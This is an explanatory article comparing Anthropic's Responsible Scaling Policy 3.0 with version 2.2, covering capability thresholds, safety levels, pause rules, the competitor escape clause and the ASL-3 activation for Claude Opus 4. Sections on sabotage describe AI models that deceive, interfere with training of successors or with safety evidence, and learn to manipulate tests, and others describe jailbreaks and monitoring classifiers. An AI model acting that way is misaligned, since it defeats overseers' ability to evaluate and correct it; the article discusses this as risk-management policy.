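# What Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 changed from version 2.2

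## What is the Responsible Scaling Policy?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses to manage catastrophic risks from its AI. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, required the company to have specified protections in place before training or releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities, and to pause training if the required security was missing. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, drops this general rule. It commits Anthropic to maintain its existing protections, to publish regular risk assessments and a list of safety goals, and to delay development only in certain competitive situations. Most of the stronger protections for future models are now recommendations to the whole industry.

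The policy covers only the worst outcomes. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. Version 3.0 gives no figures and uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A separate usage policy covers misinformation, fraud and other everyday misuse.

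### If-then commitments

Under the original policy, if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if Y is not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Suppose a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a biological weapon. Karnofsky calls that ability a tripwire. Once a model has it, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model or even keep it.

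The example needs both protections because an attacker can get the dangerous advice either by jailbreaking the model or by stealing its weights. A jailbreak is a pattern of dialogue that gets a model to break its own rules. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without its owner's controls and undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests. Preventing jailbreaks therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who has the weights.

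Security also has to be ready by the time a model exists, because a thief can steal the model before the company releases it. Most controls on users can wait until someone is about to use the model, since customers cannot use an unreleased model to build a weapon. This is why the pause on training in version 2.2 depended on security alone.

Karnofsky's case for such commitments is partly political. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can agree on the same conditional, since it commits the sceptics to little more than some testing. It is hard, though, to find out whether the condition has been met. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a model and see whether they could make and release a weapon. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them probably cannot stand in for an expert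 adviser, but doing well does not show that it can. Anthropic later gave this ambiguity as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.

### Thresholds and safety levels

In version 2.2, the "if" of the conditional was a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which existing protections would no longer suffice. The "then" was the set of Required Safeguards for that threshold. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name it adapted from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level had a deployment standard, which guarded against misuse by customers and employees, and a security standard, which guarded against theft of the weights.

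ASL-2, the baseline, required Anthropic to train models to refuse harmful requests, detect misuse automatically, and maintain security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. Under ASL-3, the deployed system also had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the model weights had to be well protected against criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. The standard did not cover states that target the company specifically, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. ASL-4 was to cover attackers backed by states, but Anthropic never wrote it out in detail.

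Biological weapons fell under the CBRN thresholds (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic compared what an attacker could do with full access to the model against what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. The attacker was assumed to have money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. A model that reached CBRN-3 needed both ASL-3 standards. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4.

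Two more thresholds covered AI that does AI research. A model reached the first, AI R&D-4, once it could do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. This threshold required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. A model reached the second, AI R&D-5, once it could dramatically speed up AI progress. This threshold required at least ASL-4 security.

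Anthropic defined "dramatically" as roughly thousandfold growth in effective compute in one year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. By Anthropic's rough estimate, from 2018 to 2024 computing power for the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training run added a factor of 3. Together these give about 35-fold growth a year, so the threshold is roughly 35 squared, or two years of progress in one. Version 3.0 still uses two years of progress in one to define a "highly capable" model.

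Version 2.2 also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, so uncertainty alone was enough to require the stronger safeguards.

### From METR's proposal to version 2.2

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, developed the general idea behind the policy with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic credited both in version 1.0, which took effect on 19 September 2023. METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* a week later.

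METR wanted a developer to state which observed abilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections would contain the risk, and how it would test for early warning signs. The developer should also be prepared to pause if protections fell behind, and should let outsiders check that it kept its commitments. METR already recognized that the policies could increase risk if careful companies slowed down while careless ones did not. It therefore allowed a developer that had exhausted other means of stopping dangerous rivals to continue scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

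In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. This commitment later drew the most attention, and Anthropic called it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to British government proposals. The company also promised to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define each new safety level before training models that belonged to the level below. It could imagine loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

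Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 October 2024. Until then, "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the protections around it. Version 2.0 kept the term for the protections and introduced capability thresholds and Required Safeguards as separate concepts. It added a threshold for AI research and downgraded an older one, for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided, to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. It also replaced fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far from the thresholds, and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Williams and Freund note that the exception for competitors expanded from a narrow emergency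 in version 1.0 to a broader clause about any rival that passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) nonetheless describes Anthropic's core commitment as unchanged. Anthropic also admitted there to some small lapses under the first version, including a set of evaluations finished three days late.

Version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, added a CBRN-4 threshold and split the AI research threshold in two. Anthropic describes these updates as minor in its version history. According to the changelog, Anthropic also dropped its 2023 promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat levels.

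Version 2.2 changed very little, but it narrowed the list of people against whom the ASL-3 security standard had to protect the model weights. Version 2.1 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees were in a position to steal the weights. For AI R&D-4, it said that the danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which mostly did not depend on theft. This reasoning is specific to these two thresholds and would not apply to a model that a hostile state badly wanted. Anthropic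 activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models later in the month it released version 2.2, according to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026).

### Who decides

Anthropic writes the policy, applies it and can amend it. Several governments now require AI developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, and Anthropic meets those requirements partly through separate compliance documents.

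The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee, oversees the policy day to day, receives reports of violations and settles questions of interpretation. Co-founder Sam McCandlish was the first RSO, and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over in October 2024. Under both versions 2.2 and 3.0, the chief executive and the RSO together make the final decision on whether the safety evidence is good enough to go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the Board of Directors must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

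The Trust has five trustees and is meant to keep them free of any financial interest in Anthropic. They choose new trustees in consultation with the company. The Trust receives the main risk documents, but neither version of the policy lets it veto amendments. Its main influence comes from a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, who do vote on amendments. In April 2026, some weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the Board. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a director.

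### Versions 2.2 and 3.0 side by side

Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite. Williams and Freund point out that it kept the protections already in force. Most of the differences therefore concern models more capable than those of early 2026.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required security not ready | Pause training until it is | No general pause rule |
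| Stronger future safeguards | Requirements on Anthropic | Mostly recommendations to the whole industry |
| Form of the safeguards | Numbered levels (ASLs) with criteria | A "strong argument" that risk is contained; existing ASL-3 protections stay |
| Competitors | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones | Anthropic delays if it clearly leads, or to match rivals that all have strong safety measures |
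| Weapons thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological only, divided into non-novel and novel |
| AI research thresholds | Two: entry-level researcher automated; dramatic acceleration | One: two years of progress in a single year |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Part of the affirmative case at AI R&D-4 | A threshold of its own |
| Cyber operations | Under assessment, with no threshold | Not listed |
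| Security against state attackers | ASL-4 security required at AI R&D-5 | Roughly RAND SL4, recommended to the industry |
| Main public documents | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports with each deployment | Risk Report every three to six months; Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Outside review | Yearly check of procedures | Yearly check of procedures; review of Risk Reports that cover highly capable models and are significantly redacted |
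| Decision to proceed | Chief executive and RSO | The same, plus Board and LTBT approval if marginal risk plays a major role |

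## When did version 2.2 require Anthropic to stop?

Version 2.2 had one explicit rule about pausing training. If a model in training became as capable as an existing model that needed ASL-3 security, and Anthropic did not yet have that security, Anthropic had to pause training until it did. Several steps came before that point, and most of them gave Anthropic a way to continue.

### Testing a new model

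The procedure began with a preliminary assessment, in which Anthropic checked whether each model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model qualified if its effective compute, as measured by automated tests in risky domains, had grown at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques had built up. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second condition because it had no way to measure the size of those improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the RSO could order a full assessment anyway.

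A model's effective compute has grown K-fold if it does as well on the relevant tasks as an older model would have done with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining, the long first phase of training, on a weighted mix of data from fields such as coding and science. It called the measurement an open research question and said it might switch to another metric. Anthropic roughly estimated that from 2018 to 2024, more computing power and better algorithms together increased the leading models' effective compute about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes a little under seven months, so the two triggers would have occurred about equally often.

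A notably more capable model then went through a comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold unless widely available techniques for improving finished models advanced surprisingly fast. To do this, it had to map the most likely routes to catastrophe, provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, and informally forecast how the results would change before the next round. It also had to test versions without safety training, because an attacker might steal or jailbreak the model.

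Anthropic could rule out both AI research thresholds without further argument if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

The findings went into a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the RSO decided whether it showed that the model was sufficiently below the capability threshold. If they decided to deploy the model, they had to tell the Board and the LTBT beforehand, but they did not need approval from either. If the report did not show this, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected that it might have to do this for a substantial period, with models that it could not show were close to a threshold but could not rule out either. For a model just below the threshold, the RSO could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until ASL-3 protections were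 ready.

### What each threshold required

| Threshold | Ability | Security | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a weapon and use it | ASL-3 | ASL-3 deployment standard |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 deployment standard expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Does the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 | Affirmative case about models with goals of their own |
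| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speeds up AI progress, to about two years' worth in one | At least ASL-4 | Affirmative case expected |

Under Anthropic's working definition, a model reached CBRN-4 if it would let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. For CBRN-3, Anthropic kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would call for stronger protections.

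Anthropic promised more detail on ASL-4 in a later update. Under version 2.2, the company had to describe the Required Safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

Until version 2.1 dropped the deadline, the policy required Anthropic to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the main version history did not explicitly mention the removal. Anthropic replied, correctly, that the current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. But those thresholds only determine when stronger protections are due. The protections themselves were still unwritten, so Anthropic could not check its security against them.

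### What happened if the safeguards were not ready

Once a model needed ASL-3, Anthropic had to assess its own protections. The deployment standard required evidence from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the system. Anthropic also had to show that it could find and fix jailbreaks quickly. The security standard required an analysis of likely attacks, controls on access to the weights, monitoring, and plans for independent audits. A Safeguards Report went to the chief executive and the RSO, who again made the decision. A second capability assessment had to confirm that the model did not need more than ASL-3. If they approved the protections and the assessment confirmed that ASL-3 was enough, Anthropic could deploy the model and train stronger ones.

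Section 6.2 covered what Anthropic had to do if a model required ASL-3 safeguards that it could not implement immediately. The company had to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until those safeguards were in place. The chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures if these gave the same level of assurance as the missing standard. For a deployed model, Anthropic might block some responses, use a weaker model for certain subjects or make its monitoring more sensitive. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed least for customers. To improve security, it might keep the model's weights on an isolated network used for nothing else.

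If interim measures were not enough, the policy called for Anthropic to withdraw the model from use and replace it with one below the threshold or, if the problem was security, to delete the weights. Anthropic wrote that these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

Under a separate rule, Anthropic would not train a model with "comparable or greater capabilities" to one that required ASL-3 security until Anthropic had that security in place. It would monitor each new model's capabilities during pretraining and compare them with the existing model's. If they were comparable or greater, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented the ASL-3 security standard and established that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

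Footnote 13 narrowed the rule in two ways. It defined "comparable or greater" as at least 1x the existing model's effective compute. Without ASL-3 security, Anthropic could therefore still train weaker models, and it could start a new training run and continue until the new model reached that level. The footnote also let training continue if Anthropic met only the security standard. Anthropic could then train a dangerous model without a working defence against jailbreaks, although it could not offer that model to the public.

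It is less clear whether interim measures could have ended a pause. They could allow Anthropic to keep storing or using an existing model, but the rule on training referred to the ASL-3 security standard itself. On a strict reading, equivalent interim measures would not have been enough.

### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, the company applied the stronger protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed CBRN-3.

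One of the main pieces of evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources and scored 25 percent on average. A group that also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would indicate significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was therefore acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That judgment seems right, because the groups were small and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the trial could hardly distinguish 2.53 from 2.8.

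Other tests were also ambiguous. On two long virology tasks, a score above 80 percent counted as evidence that the model had the ability, and a score below 50 percent as evidence that it did not. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other. Biosecurity experts from the consultancy Deloitte found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, had a ratio of only 1.70 in the planning trial and stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 for both models, partly because Opus 4 did about as well as the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on harder tasks in creative and computational biology.

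The new protections against misuse relied on classifiers, separate language models that monitor conversations and block dangerous content in real time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the classifiers targeted universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a system's safeguards. Making a weapon takes a long series of questions, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first. Testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes for them.

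Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights now needed a second person's approval. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would give Anthropic time to notice a theft in progress. In May 2025 these limits were still preliminary. Security staff made up 5.2 percent of employees, just inside the expected range of 5 to 10 percent.

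Anthropic staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Others had a less demanding standard in mind, which Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met even without the new limits on outgoing data. Version 2.2 settled the matter shortly before the activation by excluding such insiders from the standard.

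Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* left open a return to ASL-2 if further testing cleared Opus 4. Meanwhile, the company had met the condition in the pause rule, so the rule no longer applied to any model for which ASL-3 security was enough. That included models at AI R&D-4, which required the same security and a written argument called an affirmative case. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. If Anthropic had decided that the model did cross AI R&D-4, it would have had to write an affirmative case, but the pause rule would still not have applied.

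CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were therefore the thresholds that could still require Anthropic to stop. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would have abilities likely to cross them within two years.

### The escape clause

Under footnote 17, attached to the rules for amending the policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another leading developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. That developer's actions also had to pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the danger.

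If Anthropic used the clause, it had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own. It also had to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation that would reduce the risk to acceptable levels.

These terms were looser than the ones METR had proposed in 2023. Version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to try other ways of stopping the rival first, and did not specify who Anthropic had to acknowledge the risk to. It also set no standard of evidence about the rival and no limit on how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards. Comparison with a rival would have been especially hard at the higher thresholds, because Anthropic had not written an ASL-4 standard to compare against.

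Williams and Freund conclude that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. That is a fair reading, but the condition was about other companies' conduct, so missing its own security target did not entitle Anthropic to use the clause. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 without ever invoking the clause.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose version 2.2 is still in force and Anthropic has just finished training a model. Anthropic cannot show that the model is safely below AI R&D-5, and the company's security would stop criminal groups but not a determined state.

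Anthropic would have to treat the AI R&D-5 threshold as crossed, and even this step would take a good deal of judgement. The policy defined the threshold by growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, whoever built it, and counted projected as well as observed growth. Anthropic would have to forecast a year of progress across the industry and decide how much of it to attribute to its own model.

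The model now needs at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic should have described that standard before training a model at this level. If the result was unexpected and the standard is still unwritten, Anthropic has already missed its deadline.

Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model above a threshold only if ASL-3 safeguards were in place and the model was far enough from the next set of thresholds. This model fails the second condition, so Anthropic cannot release it or even store it under its current security.

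Section 6.2, however, mentioned only ASL-3, so read literally it did not provide for a pause when ASL-4 security was missing. There are still good reasons to infer one. The policy opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The pause rule also required Anthropic to establish that its security was sufficient for the model in question, and ASL-3 security is not sufficient here. If section 6.2 applied by analogy, Anthropic would have to move the weights to an isolated network that could withstand an attack by a state, or delete them if it had no such network. It could not train another model as capable as this one until it had the required security.

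People inside Anthropic understood the policy much the same way. Karnofsky writes that declaring that a model had crossed AI R&D-5 or CBRN-4 would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown in both development and deployment. He saw no plausible way to reach the required level of security within about two years, except by pausing, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

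The length of the pause would depend on how Anthropic defined ASL-4. Williams and Freund equate the ASL-4 security standard with SL4, the second-highest level in a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. But under version 2.2, AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4. RAND's highest level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND considers it "currently not possible".

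Anthropic would still have had ways to avoid the pause. It could have gathered more evidence and concluded that the model was below the threshold. It could have invoked the escape clause if a rival was about to reach the same point with weak protections. It could also have defined ASL-4 so that its existing security nearly qualified, but Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Or the Board could have amended the policy after consulting the LTBT. If none of these happened, I think version 2.2 is better read as requiring Anthropic to stop, although the obligation came from its general commitments and not from an explicit rule for this case.

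### Was it a "binary trigger"?

Semafor's February 2026 report on version 3.0 described the old policy as a "binary trigger": if AI reached a certain threshold, Anthropic would stop training it unless it could be certain the AI would be safe.

The phrase fits the pause rule for ASL-3 fairly well. The rule depended on two yes-or-no questions: whether a model in training had caught up with one that needed ASL-3 security, and whether Anthropic had that security. The rule was also stricter than an ordinary tripwire, because Anthropic had to act even when it only couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold.

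Under version 2.2, a model crossing a threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed one, and did not have to stop because the safeguards were ready. To keep training, Anthropic needed security against particular kinds of thieves, but it did not need to be certain that the model was safe or to have finished its protections against misuse. If safeguards were missing, Anthropic could try interim measures before withdrawing or deleting a model, and two executives judged whether those measures were good enough. For the models most likely to force a pause after May 2025, Anthropic had set the thresholds but had not yet written the security standard that would have let training resume.

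## What replaced the required pause in version 3.0?

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the RSO decide case by case whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Version 3.0 centres on a three-column table. The left column lists capability thresholds, and the middle column summarises what Anthropic plans to do at each one regardless of what other developers do. The right column contains Anthropic's recommendations for all frontier developers, which it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low if everyone followed them. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following these recommendations itself.

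Version 2.2 had a single list of Required Safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that this list was meant to serve three purposes at once: describe what would make AI safe worldwide, provide a framework for assessing risk in public, and push Anthropic to build protections quickly. These purposes conflict because a description of what would make AI safe may include measures that no company can achieve soon, while Karnofsky thinks a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. Version 3.0 therefore separates the recommendations from the Risk Reports, which assess the danger, and from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for Anthropic's own work. The middle column only summarises commitments and goals from these other parts of the policy.

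Anthropic still intends to use the recommendations to plan its protections and its policy work. Ideally, it wants outside bodies to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether they have done so. It suggests that auditors and standards organisations could do some of this until governments regulate it.

At each threshold in the recommendations, a developer "should make a strong argument" that certain people, or the AI systems themselves, will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists measures that such an argument will probably require, but a developer could argue for safety in another way. The recommendations do not use AI Safety Levels, though Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for its current protections. It now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future models, so it has abandoned the plan to write an ASL-4 standard.

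Karnofsky compares the new approach to how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. A developer has some freedom in how it shows that risks are low, but must address certain topics. He thinks detailed lists make sense only for protections that people already understand fairly well, such as those in ASL-3.

The comparison is limited because a drug company does not approve its own drugs. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good evidence. Version 2.2 also let Anthropic judge itself, but at ASL-3 its executives had to apply written criteria that outsiders could read and hold them to.

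| Threshold in version 3.0 | Nearest equivalent in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | CBRN-3, which required ASL-3 | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | CBRN-4, expected to require ASL-4 | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use; advise policymakers | Similar argument covering well-resourced attackers; security roughly at RAND SL4 |
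| High-stakes sabotage | Affirmative case at AI R&D-4 | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | Strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research in key domains | AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security | Security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming, Risk Reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and dangerous goals; security roughly at RAND SL4 |

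### Chemical and biological weapons

Like the old CBRN-3 threshold, the threshold for non-novel weapons covers help given to people with a basic technical background. Version 3.0 adds that the weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so help with a small chemical attack would not count. It also drops the old comparison with the online resources of 2023.

Anthropic makes its firmest commitments for itself at this threshold. It will keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used, and control which trusted users can bypass them. It will keep looking for jailbreaks through red-teaming, threat intelligence and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It will also maintain its security controls. The details may change, but the protections must remain at least as strong. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation to the industry at this threshold,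 but it doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting.

The security measures that Anthropic recommends for developers look weaker than the ones it already had to take itself. It suggests that developers will need precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control of software updates. In version 2.2, ASL-2 aimed to stop such theft, and ASL-3 went further. A developer would still have to argue that theft of its model would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

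The threshold for novel weapons replaces CBRN-4, which covered substantial help to a state weapons programme, even if the model only made existing processes much faster. Under version 3.0, the weapon must be capable of causing far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A model that helped a state produce a familiar pathogen more quickly might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The new threshold is also broader in one way, because the people receiving help no longer have to work for a state. Mowshowitz considers the new threshold a very high bar and suspects that no chemical weapon could meet it. Anthropic revised the wording again in May 2026.

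In place of the ASL-4 standards, Anthropic now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, covering the most likely routes to a novel weapon. It will also identify the most worrying routes and recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to them.

The policy's recommendation to the industry goes further than Anthropic's own commitments. Under it, even well-funded, well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Meeting this standard would probably require security at about the level of RAND SL4, which Anthropic does not promise to reach. Extending the classifiers to more subjects would not be enough, since they do not protect against theft.

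Version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic does not explain this in the new text, and suggest that it may now think these risks unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz guesses, less charitably, that Anthropic removed cyber operations because its models would now pass every test. There is little evidence for either explanation.

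Version 2.2 never set a threshold for cyber operations or required any safeguards for them, so the practical loss was smaller than it may appear. Anthropic had promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, document notable results, and consider restricting access to models with advanced abilities. The RSP no longer requires these steps, though Anthropic can still take them.

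### Sabotage by AI systems

The sabotage threshold is new, and it depends partly on how an organisation uses a model, so the same model could cross it at one company and not at another. A model crosses it if people rely on it heavily, give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly fail to stop it from doing serious, lasting damage. The model must also have a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and to deceive.

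For now, Anthropic is mainly concerned with AI companies, including itself. A model that writes much of a company's code might interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Such sabotage would matter if it made a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a proportional increase of 50 percent or more as an example, which would include a rise in the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 3 percent.

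Anthropic commits to reporting what its models can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them and how much risk it thinks they pose, regardless of what other developers do. It recommends that all developers go further and make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, a developer might only need to show that its models are not capable of it. Later, it would probably have to restrict what its models can access, review their code, monitor their behaviour, and provide evidence that they are not inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation, but warns that future models may learn to recognise and manipulate tests.

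Risk Reports partly replace the affirmative case that version 2.2 required at AI R&D-4. They can contain the same evidence, but Anthropic does not have to conclude that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It would meet this part of the policy even if it found and reported a high risk of sabotage.

Version 3.0 also improves on version 2.2 by requiring Anthropic to assess sabotage in every Risk Report, even if no model can yet do a junior researcher's whole job. Anthropic had already published one such assessment voluntarily, for Claude Opus 4.6.

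### Automated research

A model reaches the last threshold if it can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples include energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic will test only for AI research, because this is easier to measure and current models are probably best suited to it. Faster AI research could also bring the other dangers on the list much sooner.

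The working definition comes from AI R&D-5: a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.0 omits the calculation behind the old figure of roughly thousandfold growth, in which Anthropic squared the combined yearly effect of computing power, algorithms and later improvements:

(4.2 × 2.8 × 3)² ≈ 35² ≈ 1,200

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs, and the last of them was informal. The threshold would be about 550 if improvements after training had added a factor of 2 a year, and about 2,200 if they had added a factor of 4.

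Version 3.0 was also somewhat unclear about what had to double. It could be read as meaning the productivity of researchers, but Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the overall rate of progress. Doubling the rate of progress is harder, because researchers who work faster do not automatically get more chips. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year while the other two kinds of progress go twice as fast, the total is 4.2 × 2.8² × 3², or about 300-fold growth, well short of the threshold. Without faster growth in computing power, those two kinds of progress would have to go about 2.7 times as fast as before to reach it.

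Version 3.0 has no equivalent of AI R&D-4, which a model could reach by replacing an entry-level researcher, even if it hardly changed the overall pace of AI progress. The duties specific to automated research now begin only when a model could double that pace. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, so merging the thresholds mainly removed an earlier point at which the company had to show that the risk was acceptable. The sabotage reports fill some of this gap.

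Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements. Mowshowitz also wants a threshold between the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 and those of a model that could set off runaway progress. The case for this is strong, because a model that can double the rate of progress leaves a company less time to prepare for the next one, so it is better to start preparing earlier.

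Version 3.0 also drops the burden of proof that version 2.2 placed on Anthropic. A model now counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it could double the pace of progress; doubt alone is no longer enough. The quality of Anthropic's assessments therefore matters more. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first assessment of automated research and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion that the risk was very low.

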